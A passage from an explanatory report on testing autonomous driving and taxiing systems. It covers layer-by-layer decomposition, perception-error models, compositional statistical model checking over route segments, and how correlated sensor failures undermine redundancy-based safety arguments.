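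Marabou needs the network's weights, so this method requires more access than the split at the object list. Other work on taxiing has required less access. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how testers at Berkeley searched for failures of TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, by varying six meaningful features, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation. They didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so they couldn't aim the search at known gaps in the training data.

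### Testing layer by layer

Engineers can also divide the driving system into layers and test each one separately. Amersbach and Winner call this functional decomposition and use six layers, based on an analysis of how people drive. The first three cover perception, including detecting and classifying objects, and the other three cover prediction, planning and execution. Each layer needs its own pass criteria, which engineers derive from the requirement on the whole car. If the car must not hit an obstacle, for example, perception has to detect the obstacle early enough and the planner has to choose a manoeuvre that avoids it.

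Amersbach and Winner estimated how many tests decomposition would save for an automated motorway driver in nine scenarios. Trying every combination of conditions would take about 10³¹ tests, so they aimed for t-wise coverage, in which every combination of values of any t conditions appears in at least one test. If four conditions have 36, 20, 10 and 5 possible values, trying every combination takes 36,000 tests. Covering every pair takes at least 36 × 20 = 720, because each test contains only one combination of values for the two conditions with the most values. They estimated the number of tests for t-wise coverage by multiplying the t largest numbers of values.

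| Coverage | Tests of the whole system | Tests of the separate layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 conditions | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130 times |
| Every 10 conditions | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | about 20 times |

At the truck simulator's 47 seconds per run, the time needed for the first row falls from ten years to 27 days, but the second row would still take too long to be practical.

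The reduction has three sources. Each layer depends on fewer conditions; for example, the position of the sun affects the cameras but not the planner. Similar scenarios can share their perception tests. Simpler parts may also need lower coverage, because fewer conditions have to coincide to make them fail. Lowering t by one gives about a tenfold reduction, so lower coverage accounts for a large part of the total, but it is an assumption that lower coverage is enough. Amersbach and Winner had no data on how many conditions must coincide to make a driving system or one of its layers fail, and they chose the number of values for each condition themselves. They say that nobody has yet shown that separate tests can replace tests of the whole system.

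Pass criteria for perception are also hard to set, because traffic law governs how a car behaves but doesn't specify what it must detect. In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) point out that engineers can disturb a planner's input to find which perception errors matter, but the results hold only for that planner. They instead count an object as relevant if, in the worst case, it could limit the car's safe choices. They consider one other vehicle at a time and assume that it may do anything physically possible. The resulting list defines what perception must detect and what planning can rely on. It doesn't depend on the planner, but it includes many objects that a good planner could safely ignore.

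### Errors that last

The main objection to separate tests is that errors in successive frames aren't independent, as in the earlier example of a misclassified object. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, at ten frames a second, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses them for a whole second. With independent misses, the chance of this in a given second would be 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance is

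0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

That is nearly 400 million times higher, yet a test on separate images would give an error rate of 10% in both cases.

Errors also depend on the car's own movements. Braking late brings the car closer to an object, changing lanes can put a truck between the car and a cyclist, and each change in the view changes the errors that follow. Recorded images contain only the views from the recording vehicle. In the taxiing study, the failure occurred because earlier disturbances had steered the aircraft to a gap between the dashes.

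One reply is to put a perception-error model into the simulation. Piazzoni and colleagues define it as a function that takes the true list of objects W and returns the list that the car would perceive:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

E stands for the errors, including missed objects. The planner reacts to the object list with these errors, the car moves, and the model calculates new errors from the new positions. The simulator doesn't have to produce any images, and every search method that works on a few numbers per vehicle can be applied to the errors.

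To make errors persist over time, Piazzoni and colleagues used a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it a moment ago. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre-wide rings, and used four visibility levels to account for partly hidden objects. Each combination of sector, ring and visibility level has its own chain and its own bell curve for position errors, which together have seven parameters. They fitted these parameters by running the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each and comparing its output with hand-labelled objects. Where data were scarce, they smoothed the parameters towards those of neighbouring zones.

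They then ran Apollo's planner in three simulated scenarios, 500 times for each set of sensors. The table shows how often the car came within 1 metre of the obstacle, which they consider as serious as a collision.

| Sensors | Pedestrian steps out | Slow vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

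The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other sensors did, so its detection rate did not predict this result. Its large position error was the cause, because it kept the planner from predicting a collision. With the camera, the combined scenario was also safer than either scenario alone, because the car drove more slowly when there were two obstacles.

Perception-error models also make the probability of rare failures easier to estimate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) combines such a model with importance sampling that adapts to the current state. The paper reports accurate failure probabilities for an automatic braking system with a camera-based detector, using a manageable number of simulations.

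### How good are the error models?

A Markov chain only partly answers the objection. In a fixed zone, it gives a pedestrian the system has missed for five seconds the same chance of being detected next as one missed for half a second. If the real cause is unusual clothing, the system may keep missing that person. The model of Piazzoni and colleagues also treats each object separately, so it would rarely make several vehicles disappear at once, although this can happen when low sun blinds a camera.

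An average error rate can hide a cause that many errors share, such as lighting. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an error model for TaxiNet, a table based on 11,108 test images that records how often the network reports one position when the aircraft is in another. Building the table requires only black-box access to the network. A later study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), built separate tables for bright and dark images. It compared 20 steps in constant light with a pooled version that redraws the lighting at every step.

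For example, suppose the network is wrong 1% of the time in bright light and 30% of the time in the dark, half of all runs are dark, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five errors in a row. If the light changes at random from step to step, the chance of five errors in a given stretch of five steps is 0.155⁵, or about 0.00009. If the light stays the same throughout a run, the chance is about 0.0012, or 14 times higher. Separate tables for bright and dark conditions fix this for lighting, but the same problem remains for any lasting condition that nobody has thought to include.

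Piazzoni and colleagues accept an error model as valid only if the car behaves as it would with its real sensors and perception software. If the model comes from real data, checking this requires physical tests. Checking whether the errors have the right size and distribution is easier, but they consider it less effective. The choice of check matters most for a search, because a search deliberately looks for unusual sequences of errors, which are rare in the data. A crash found with an error model is therefore only a candidate failure, like a misclassified image in compositional falsification, until the tester reproduces it with the real perception software.

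### Driving models without an object list

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns camera images into a planned path. If the network never passes an object list to a separate planner, the tester has nowhere to insert perfect perception, useless perception or an error model.

The tester can still edit the images. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deleted a pedestrian from real camera frames and compared the paths a model planned from the original and edited frames. The edited frame simulates a missed detection, as in the second step of compositional falsification. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but only 8.5% of the edited ones.

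One study tested six published models on 246 scenes from Singapore. The recording car was standing still in most of them, so the models were also tested with the car's speed given as 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within 1 metre of where the pedestrian would be. Seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan in those cases, but only 15 plans (1.9%) moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of distance from the pedestrian. For every model, making the lighting look like night shifted the plan more on average than removing the pedestrian did.

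This result may be less alarming than it looks because the test was open-loop. The car never carried out the plans, so the models could not respond to what happened next. The plans covered only 2.5 seconds, and a model might have braked later. Some of the models also take in several past frames, which would have shown the car standing still while the speed input indicated that it was moving. One of the six models was trained only in simulation.

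Open-loop results can differ greatly from what happens when the model drives. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap for models that generate their paths by diffusion and related methods, even in photorealistic simulators. According to *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), planning more often and over shorter time horizons doesn't necessarily close the gap.

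Testing such a model in closed loop means generating new camera images at every step, which brings back the work that the split was meant to avoid. The tester can keep the search small by varying only a few features of the scene, as Dreossi and colleagues did with position and brightness, but every trial still requires running the complete model on realistic images from every camera. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents such a simulator, lists among its requirements that the images match those from the real cameras in number, calibration, resolution and pixel statistics. Otherwise, flaws in the generated images cause perception errors that real images would not, and a crash in the simulator might not happen on the road.

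## Can results from short scenarios be combined into a result for a long journey?

Even when every trial has to run a complete driving model on realistic images, a tester can save work by making the trials shorter. A drive across a city consists of straight roads, intersections and roundabouts that also occur in other drives. If the tester could simulate each kind of stretch separately and combine the results, a few thousand short runs might answer questions about many routes.

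### Statistical model checking

Much of the work on this idea uses statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system meets a formal requirement by simulating it many times. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that the tester only has to be able to run the system, but everything that varies needs a probability. If nobody can say how likely a driver is to turn left, the simulator can't sample the turn and the method doesn't apply.

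The estimate itself is plain Monte Carlo. Statistical model checking adds a guarantee, which often comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent runs that each either meet the requirement or don't, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted risk of a wrong answer, gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, according to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024). With 1,000 runs, the margin of error is 0.043.

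The formula holds for any true probability, so it is safe but requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin of 0.01. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. Many tools have the opposite problem and give wrong answers more often than their stated error rates allow. Budde and colleagues found a valid guarantee in only two of ten tools that set the number of runs to meet a required margin.

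Hoeffding's margin is also absolute, so it suits common events better than rare ones. To measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, ε has to be 10⁻⁷, and Hoeffding's formula requires 1.8 × 10¹⁴ runs. The earlier Monte Carlo formula requires about 3.8 × 10⁸ runs at the same confidence.

### Building routes from a few parts

A primitive scenario is a short driving situation with a defined beginning and end, such as crossing one intersection. A composite scenario joins several of them. Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios, lets testers put primitives in a fixed order, pick one at random or shuffle a set of them. (This splits the route, whereas *ScenicProver* (2025) splits the system under test.)

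Four primitives can form 4⁵ = 1,024 five-segment routes. Testing each route with 1,000 runs would take about a million long simulations, all made up of the same four kinds of segment.

Testing whole routes can also waste simulations on segments where no failures occur. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) tested a route that began on a straight road and then branched three ways at an intersection. The cars never broke the rule on the straight road, but whole-route testing simulated that road 639 times, compared with 76 times for their method.

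### Why failure rates can't simply be chained

Suppose a car fails in a segment with probability 0.001 if it enters in the centre of its lane and 0.02 if it enters off-centre. A car that enters centred leaves centred with probability 0.9 and off-centre with probability 0.099. If the car starts centred and drives two such segments, it can fail in three ways:

- It fails in the first segment, with probability 0.001.
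- It leaves the first segment centred and fails in the second, with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009.
- It leaves the first segment off-centre and fails in the second, with probability 0.099 × 0.02 = 0.00198.

The total failure probability is 0.00388. A tester who measured 0.001 for one segment and treated the two segments as independent would get 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.0020, about half that. The tenth of cars that enter the second segment off-centre account for half of all failures.

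The estimate can also be too high. If the tester started half of the single-segment runs off-centre to be thorough, the measured failure rate would be 0.0105. Chaining two such segments would give 0.021, more than five times the true rate.

### Starting each segment where the last one ended

Yalcinkaya and colleagues avoid both errors by saving the state at the end of each run and starting the next segment's runs from those states. They then multiply the probabilities of meeting the requirement in each segment and average over the branches. Multiplying is exact only if the saved states come from runs that have met the requirement so far.

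The test used two simulated cars. The first drove through the city and turned left, turned right or went straight on with equal probability. The second used a camera to follow it and had to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind. Roadside obstacles could confuse its vision. Combining results from short scenarios gave an estimated success probability of 0.90, compared with 0.88 from whole routes, and took 3.85 times fewer simulation steps. With a sampling scheme that spreads the starting conditions more evenly, the estimates were 0.91 and 0.89, with 4.18 times fewer steps. Searching for a single failure using short scenarios took about half as many steps as searching whole routes.

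A harder version added a first segment with either a wall or oil barrels in the road. The combined estimates were 0.73 and 0.66 for the two sampling schemes, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 from whole routes. The separate results also showed that the cars had more trouble with the wall. With the simpler sampling, they succeeded in 63% of the runs with the wall and 94% of those with the barrels.

These comparisons can't detect small errors. The whole-route figure of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.025, and each whole-route estimate in the harder version came from only 100 runs, so its margin is about 0.09. The combined method also stopped simulating a segment once the average end position had settled, which is weak evidence that it had sampled unusual end positions well. In one of the harder tests, it ran the middle segment only eight times, so the 105 runs that followed started from at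 most eight different states.

The segments also have to run in order, because each one starts from the end states of the one before. If a roundabout replaces the straight road, the tester has to simulate the intersection again from the new end states. The method works only for memoryless requirements, such as keeping a distance of 5 to 15 metres, which the tester can check at each moment without knowing what happened before. Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia (2024), in *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, named requirements with memory as the next step.

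### Requirements with memory

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, October 2026) combines results from short scenarios into a result for a longer journey. One of its requirements, 2-Stop, forbids the car from nearly stopping more than once. A car that nearly stops once on the straight road and once at the intersection breaks this rule, even though it broke no rule in either segment alone.

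They write the requirement as an automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them as the run proceeds. The automaton for 2-Stop needs only three states: no stops so far, one stop, and violated. Suppose that in each segment a car makes no stops with probability 0.7, one with probability 0.25 and more than one with probability 0.05, whatever happened before. The tester carries the probabilities of the three states across the join:

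| | No stops | One stop | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one segment | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After two segments | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The car meets the requirement with probability 0.84. Multiplying the two segments' separate results would give 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

In general, if μ(q) is the probability of being in automaton state q at the join, then after the next segment

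μ′(q′) = Σ μ(q) · (share of the segment's runs that take the automaton from q to q′)

where the sum covers every state q. Finding these shares takes no new simulation, because the tester can replay each stored run through the automaton from every possible starting state. For requirements that something must eventually happen, the tester calculates the probability that it never happens and subtracts that from one.

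### Reweighting the stored runs

The automaton records the history that matters for the requirement, but not where the car is. Stored runs of the intersection start from states the tester chose, while a car on a real route enters the intersection in whatever state it left the previous segment.

Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They give each stored run the weight

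o_q(s) / ι(s)

where s is the state in which the run began, ι(s) is the density of that state among the stored runs' starting states, and o_q(s) is its density among cars that leave the previous segment with the automaton in state q.

In the lane example, suppose half of the second segment's stored runs begin centred and half off-centre. Of the cars that survive the first segment, 90.1% arrive centred and 9.9% off-centre, so their runs get weights of about 1.8 and 0.2. The second segment's weighted failure rate is 0.00288, and 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00288 gives the correct total of 0.00388.

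This weight compares only the starting states, whereas the earlier likelihood ratios were products over all the steps of a run. From the same starting state, a stored run and a real one follow the same probabilities, as long as the future depends only on the current state. Lengthening a segment therefore doesn't make the weights worse, but each additional join adds its own error.

When positions and speeds are real-valued, the tester has to estimate both densities from samples. Pomalapally and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on each observed state and averages the curves.

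### Testing the method on 28 cases

The test used the driving simulator MetaDrive and its built-in neural driving policy. Pomalapally and colleagues joined four primitives (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) into seven composites. They checked each composite against 2-Stop and three other requirements. Tollgate forbids driving slowly for more than three steps in a row, V-Shaped requires the car to go fast, then slow, then fast again, and Sustained requires three consecutive steps of strong steering. They ran each primitive and, for comparison, each composite 1,000 times. The table shows the estimated probabilities of meeting the Tollgate requirement.

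| Route | Whole route | Combined segments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | 0.675 | 0.707 | +0.032 |
| Straight, intersection, straight | 0.652 | 0.690 | +0.038 |
| Straight, roundabout, curve | 0.431 | 0.474 | +0.043 |
| Curve, straight, intersection, straight | 0.567 | 0.621 | +0.054 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 |
| Straight, then a curve, intersection or roundabout at random | 0.980 | 0.958 | −0.022 |
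| Straight, then all three in random order | 0.915 | 0.894 | −0.021 |

Two independent estimates from 1,000 runs each can differ by about 0.044 by chance. Across all four requirements, 20 of the 28 differences were within that range. Reweighting adds some noise, so chance may also explain a few of the other eight. The largest difference was 0.116, for the Sustained requirement on the route with three segments in random order, where the combined estimate was 0.426 and the whole-route estimate was 0.310. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this difference to a poor match between the states in which cars left one segment and those in which the next segment's stored runs began.

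On the five routes with a fixed order, the combined method was tested on two safety rules, 2-Stop and Tollgate, and it overestimated the probability of meeting the rule in nine of the ten cases. These cases share the same runs, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. Still, overestimates do more harm than underestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

A small difference in the probability of success can also mean a large relative difference in the probability of failure. On the route with one random segment, the car broke the Tollgate rule in 2.0% of whole-route runs, but the combined estimate was 4.2%, about twice as high.

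The last two rows of the table don't fit with the others. The car meets the requirement in 67.5% of runs through a straight road and then an intersection. If the second segment is picked at random from three, with equal probability, the success rate can't exceed (1 + 1 + 0.675)/3 ≈ 0.89, but the table shows 0.98. The two random routes must therefore have used different roads or starting conditions from the rest. The seven routes probably didn't all share one set of stored runs, although the method is mainly meant to make such sharing possible.

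### What the method saves

In a second experiment, Pomalapally and colleagues gave the whole-route method 15 minutes and the combined method 15 minutes for each of its four primitives. The combined method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, because it had this extra time and its runs were shorter. Compared with each method's own earlier 1,000-run results, the combined method's estimates differed by 0.029 on average and the whole-route estimates by 0.039. These differences indicate how quickly each method's estimates stabilize, but not which method is more accurate, since a biased method can stabilize on a wrong value.

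When the four primitives had to share the 15 minutes, the average deviations were almost equal, at 0.038 and 0.039, so splitting a single route saves hardly any time. Splitting saves time when many routes use the same stored runs. Seven routes would take 105 minutes to test separately but 15 minutes to test from one shared set. For 1,024 routes, the same 15 minutes would replace more than ten days of testing.

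The most striking result of the timed experiment is less reliable. For V-Shaped on the route with three segments in random order, the whole-route method completed only 20 runs in 15 minutes, and its estimate was off by 0.275, compared with 0.014 for the combined method. After an hour, the whole-route method had completed 76 runs and was still off by 0.188. A shortage of runs doesn't easily explain that error, because at the earlier whole-route rate of 0.325, about 25 of the 76 runs should have met the requirement, give or take four, but 39 did. The timed runs probably sampled different conditions from the earlier ones.

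### Routes of any order and length

A tester often doesn't know which segments a car will meet, or in what order. Statistical model checking can't handle this unless each order has a probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, from April 2025, gives a bound that holds for every order.

It describes each segment by a summary (A, b). The matrix A contains the probabilities of entering in one state and leaving in another without a failure, and the vector b contains the probability of failure for each entry state. To complete the lane example, suppose that a car entering off-centre leaves centred with probability 0.5 and off-centre with probability 0.48. Then

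| Enters | Leaves centred (A) | Leaves off-centre (A) | Fails (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Off-centre | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Two segments in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The first entry of b₁ + A₁b₂ is 0.00388, the same as before. Repeating the calculation for ten segments gives a failure probability of 0.035 for a car that starts centred, while treating the segments as independent would give 0.010.

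One of the study's two examples was TaxiNet, the taxiing network described earlier, with 15 combinations of position and heading as its states. Each segment lasted 20 steps, in either bright or dark conditions. The table shows the highest possible probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, if the probability that it starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead is at least 0.9.

| First segment | Second segment | Failure probability |
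|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |

The figure for two bright segments depends heavily on the starting state. It rises from 0.030 to 0.215 if the aircraft instead starts at the far right with a probability of at least 0.9. Calculating all the summaries took about 80 seconds, and evaluating any sequence then took almost no time. A standard tool took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright segments.

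The bound for unknown routes relies on a condition that survives every segment. In the lane example, if a car enters with at most a 17% chance of being off-centre, its chance of failing in that segment is at most 0.0042. If it doesn't fail, its chance of being off-centre at the end is at most 16.5%, so the condition still holds for the next segment. If the same condition and the same limit ε work for every type of segment, then for k segments in any order

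P(failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For ten segments in the lane example, this gives 0.042, not far above the true 0.035.

The published bounds are much weaker. For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, ε is 0.306, so the bound reaches 0.84 after five segments. For a simulated model racing car on any combination of straights, left turns and right turns, ε is 0.74. Without left turns it falls to 0.13, so the designers can see that the problem is in the left turns. On straight track alone it is zero for any length. According to the study, the probabilities themselves are unreliable because its models are simplified.

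This approach treats the perception network as a black box, but it needs a model with a limited number of states for everything else. That makes it unsuitable for a system like the commercial truck planner, which a tester can run but can't easily write down as a table.

### Arriving in a state that nobody tested

Reweighting works only if the stored runs cover the states in which cars arrive. If cars leave the straight road at 15 m/s and all the stored intersection runs begin below 10 m/s, no weighting can show what happens at 15 m/s. The bell curves in the density estimate never reach zero, so the calculation still produces a number, based on a few runs with very large weights. A tester can check for this by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives the effective number of runs. If one run in 1,000 has half the total weight and the others share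 the rest equally, the effective number is about four.

Pomalapally and colleagues varied the layout of the intersections and the cars' initial speeds and headings to make an overlap more likely. This becomes harder as more variables are needed to describe the scene. In the standard theory of kernel density estimation, halving the typical error takes 8 times as many samples with two variables, 128 times as many with ten and 4,096 times as many with 20, the number in the left-turn scene with five vehicles. Pomalapally and colleagues expect to use the method with a moderate number of variables.

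They also assume that the controller's actions depend only on the current state. A car that fails after five misclassified frames in a row breaks this assumption if three of the errors come at the end of one segment and two at the start of the next. A driving model that uses several past camera frames also breaks it, because a stored intersection run doesn't include the frames from the road before it.

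The experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. The probabilities of meeting the Tollgate requirement ranged from 0.38 to 0.98, so even on the best route the car failed in one run out of 50. At the simulated four-way intersection in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, collision rates ranged from 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ down to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the direction the other vehicle came from. In the rarest case, 707 million ordinary runs produced 1,028 collisions. Even at the highest of these collision rates, 1,000 runs would produce fewer than one collision on average.

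Rare entry states are as much of a problem as rare failures. Suppose one car in 10,000 leaves the first segment at a dangerous angle and half of those cars crash in the next one, while all others crash with probability 10⁻⁶. The failure probability in the second segment is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the badly angled cars. If a tester runs the first segment 1,000 times, there is a 90% chance that none of the runs produces such a car. In that case, the combined estimate would be about 50 times too low, even if the tester knew the exact crash probability for every entry state. Importance sampling within the second segment wouldn't help, because the runs of the first segment would still include no badly angled cars.

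## When do results about the parts support a claim about the whole?

An estimate that is 50 times too low is hard to recognize as wrong. A false crash is much easier to expose, because the tester can replay it in the full simulator. Suppose a search over pairs of vehicles proposes 1,000 disturbance sequences that should cause a crash, but only 40 end in a collision when replayed. Splitting the system into pairs worked poorly here, and at the truck simulator's 47 seconds per run, the replays took 13 hours, most of them wasted. But all 40 collisions are genuine crashes of the full simulated system, even if the reasoning that led to them was crude.

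Replaying a single run can't check a failure probability estimated from the parts. The only direct check is to run the full simulator often enough to measure the probability, and a tester who could do that wouldn't have needed to decompose the problem. Replay can't check a claim that no failure exists either. Even if every pair of vehicles is safe, a crash that requires two other drivers may still be possible, and testing the pairs would give the tester no failure to replay.

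Regulators need claims of this second kind. He and colleagues write the claim as E[f(x)] < θ, where f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is an acceptable failure rate, such as aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To support such a claim with tests of the parts, a tester has to combine probabilities, and each method relies on a different assumption.

### Adding and multiplying

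Suppose an emergency braking system fails if perception misses the vehicle ahead (probability 2 × 10⁻⁶), the planner reacts too late (10⁻⁶) or the brakes don't respond (3 × 10⁻⁶). The probability that at least one of these happens is at most their sum, 6 × 10⁻⁶. This union bound holds however the causes depend on one another. The true probability can't be lower than that of the most likely cause, so with three causes the bound is at most three times the true value.

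The union bound needs a complete list of causes. If the list omits one with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the true failure probability is at least 17 times the supposed upper bound. The missing cause may involve more than one part. For example, perception might take 0.3 seconds to report a vehicle, as its designers intended, while the planner's designers assumed 0.1 seconds.

The union bound doesn't reduce the number of tests either. If ten parts share an overall limit of 10⁻⁶ equally, each can have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free tests per part, or 300 million in total, compared with three million for the whole system. Splitting saves work only if the parts are much faster to test, if old results remain valid after an update, or if a proof can replace some of the tests.

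Redundant parts are different because the system fails only if all of them fail. If two parts fail independently with probabilities a and b, both fail with probability ab. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the best upper bound on the probability that both fail is the smaller of a and b, which is no better than using the more reliable part alone. The statistical benefit of redundancy therefore depends on how the failures are related.

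The same gap appears when a hazard requires several errors in a row. In the earlier example of five misclassified frames, each with a probability of 0.01, assuming independence gives 10⁻¹⁰, while the bound without that assumption is 10⁻². *The missing link* (2021), which describes how to argue that a perception component is safe, calls for a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. In one example, repeated errors in an oncoming vehicle's position lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn. The expression can vary with the conditions, and each version still has to be justified.

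### The case for testing sensors separately

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, used multiplication in a commercial safety argument because it could greatly reduce the data needed. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, sets a target of no more than one accident caused by sensing mistakes per 10⁹ hours of driving. By its figures, human drivers in America have a fatal accident about once per 10⁶ hours. Testing the target directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of data, which amounts to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

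One proposed design has three sensing subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether the current situation is dangerous. Each can make a serious mistake by overlooking a danger (a "miss") or reporting one that isn't there (a "ghost"). Ghosts matter because they can make the car brake suddenly at high speed and be hit from behind.

The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at once. For each pair, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume approximate independence:

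P(both fail) ≤ c · P(first fails) · P(second fails)

where c = 1 covers full independence. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p for either kind of mistake, the union bound over three pairs and two kinds of mistake gives

P(majority is wrong) ≤ 6cp²

Two subsystems wouldn't be enough to reduce both misses and ghosts. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports a danger, the probability of a miss falls to about p², but the probability of a ghost rises to about 2p. If it brakes only when both report one, a miss has a probability of about 2p and a ghost about p².

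With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data, instead of 10⁹, are enough to test each subsystem. For planning, they use formal driving rules and a proof that a car following them won't cause an accident, so sensing is the main part that needs statistical testing.

The table uses the paper's bound to show what happens when failures overlap more. The last column is 1/p, the paper's rough measure of data.

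| When one subsystem fails, another fails too | Highest allowed p per hour | Hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| As often as usual (c = 1) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 |
| 100 times as often as usual (c = 100) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 775,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million |
| 1 time in 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million |

Even c = 100 means that when one subsystem fails, a given other one also fails in only about one of 7,700 cases. If the other one also fails in one of ten cases, most of the saving is gone.

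Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting little overlap between the failures of different sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar may report nonexistent ones when particles in the air reflect its light. These reasons are plausible, but they don't give a value for c.

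### What a shared cause does

If two subsystems each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and their failures are independent, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁸. If 1% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, that probability is about 10⁻⁶, 100 times higher. Making each subsystem ten times less likely to fail would reduce the probability of joint failure by a factor of 100 in the independent case, but by only about ten in the shared-cause case if the shared fraction stayed at 1%.

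Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) give the general formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* For two subsystems with a small failure probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Once ρ is much larger than p, the first term dominates.

The subsystems don't need a common component for this to happen. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time, and each sensor fails in 1% of foggy moments and never otherwise. Even if the sensors fail independently of each other in fog, each has an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows about the fog can get the right answer by measuring each sensor's failure rate in fog, multiplying the two rates, and multiplying the result by the probability of fog. As with the separate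 error tables for bright and dark images, this works only for conditions somebody has thought of.

Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how correlation affects the amount of test data needed. In their most favourable case, the car has to be ten times safer than German drivers were in 2019, perception may account for half of the permitted risk, and the test includes one labelled image for every ten metres of driving, with no errors. The costs below assume their lowest labelling price, about 78 cents per image.

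| Perception system | Images needed | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested as a whole | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two subsystems with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

A company could pay for the testing in the second row, but it would first have to show that the correlation between the subsystems' failures is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues find that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁸, their formula requires at least 270 million paired tests, while direct testing would take 300 million tests without a failure. The requirements are similar because correlation between rare failures shows up as cases where both subsystems fail, and those are the system failures the tester was trying to avoid counting.

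Physical arguments and design can fill part of this gap, but a company that relies on them has an engineering argument for independence rather than a statistical one.

### How much do failures overlap in practice?

The same study measured how much the errors of neural networks overlapped on small image-recognition tasks. The errors of two networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was still 0.58 when the networks had separate training images, different architectures and different starting weights. In another test, five networks were each right about 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six images in a million. They were all wrong on about 4% of images, probably because some handwritten letters are hard for any network to recognise.

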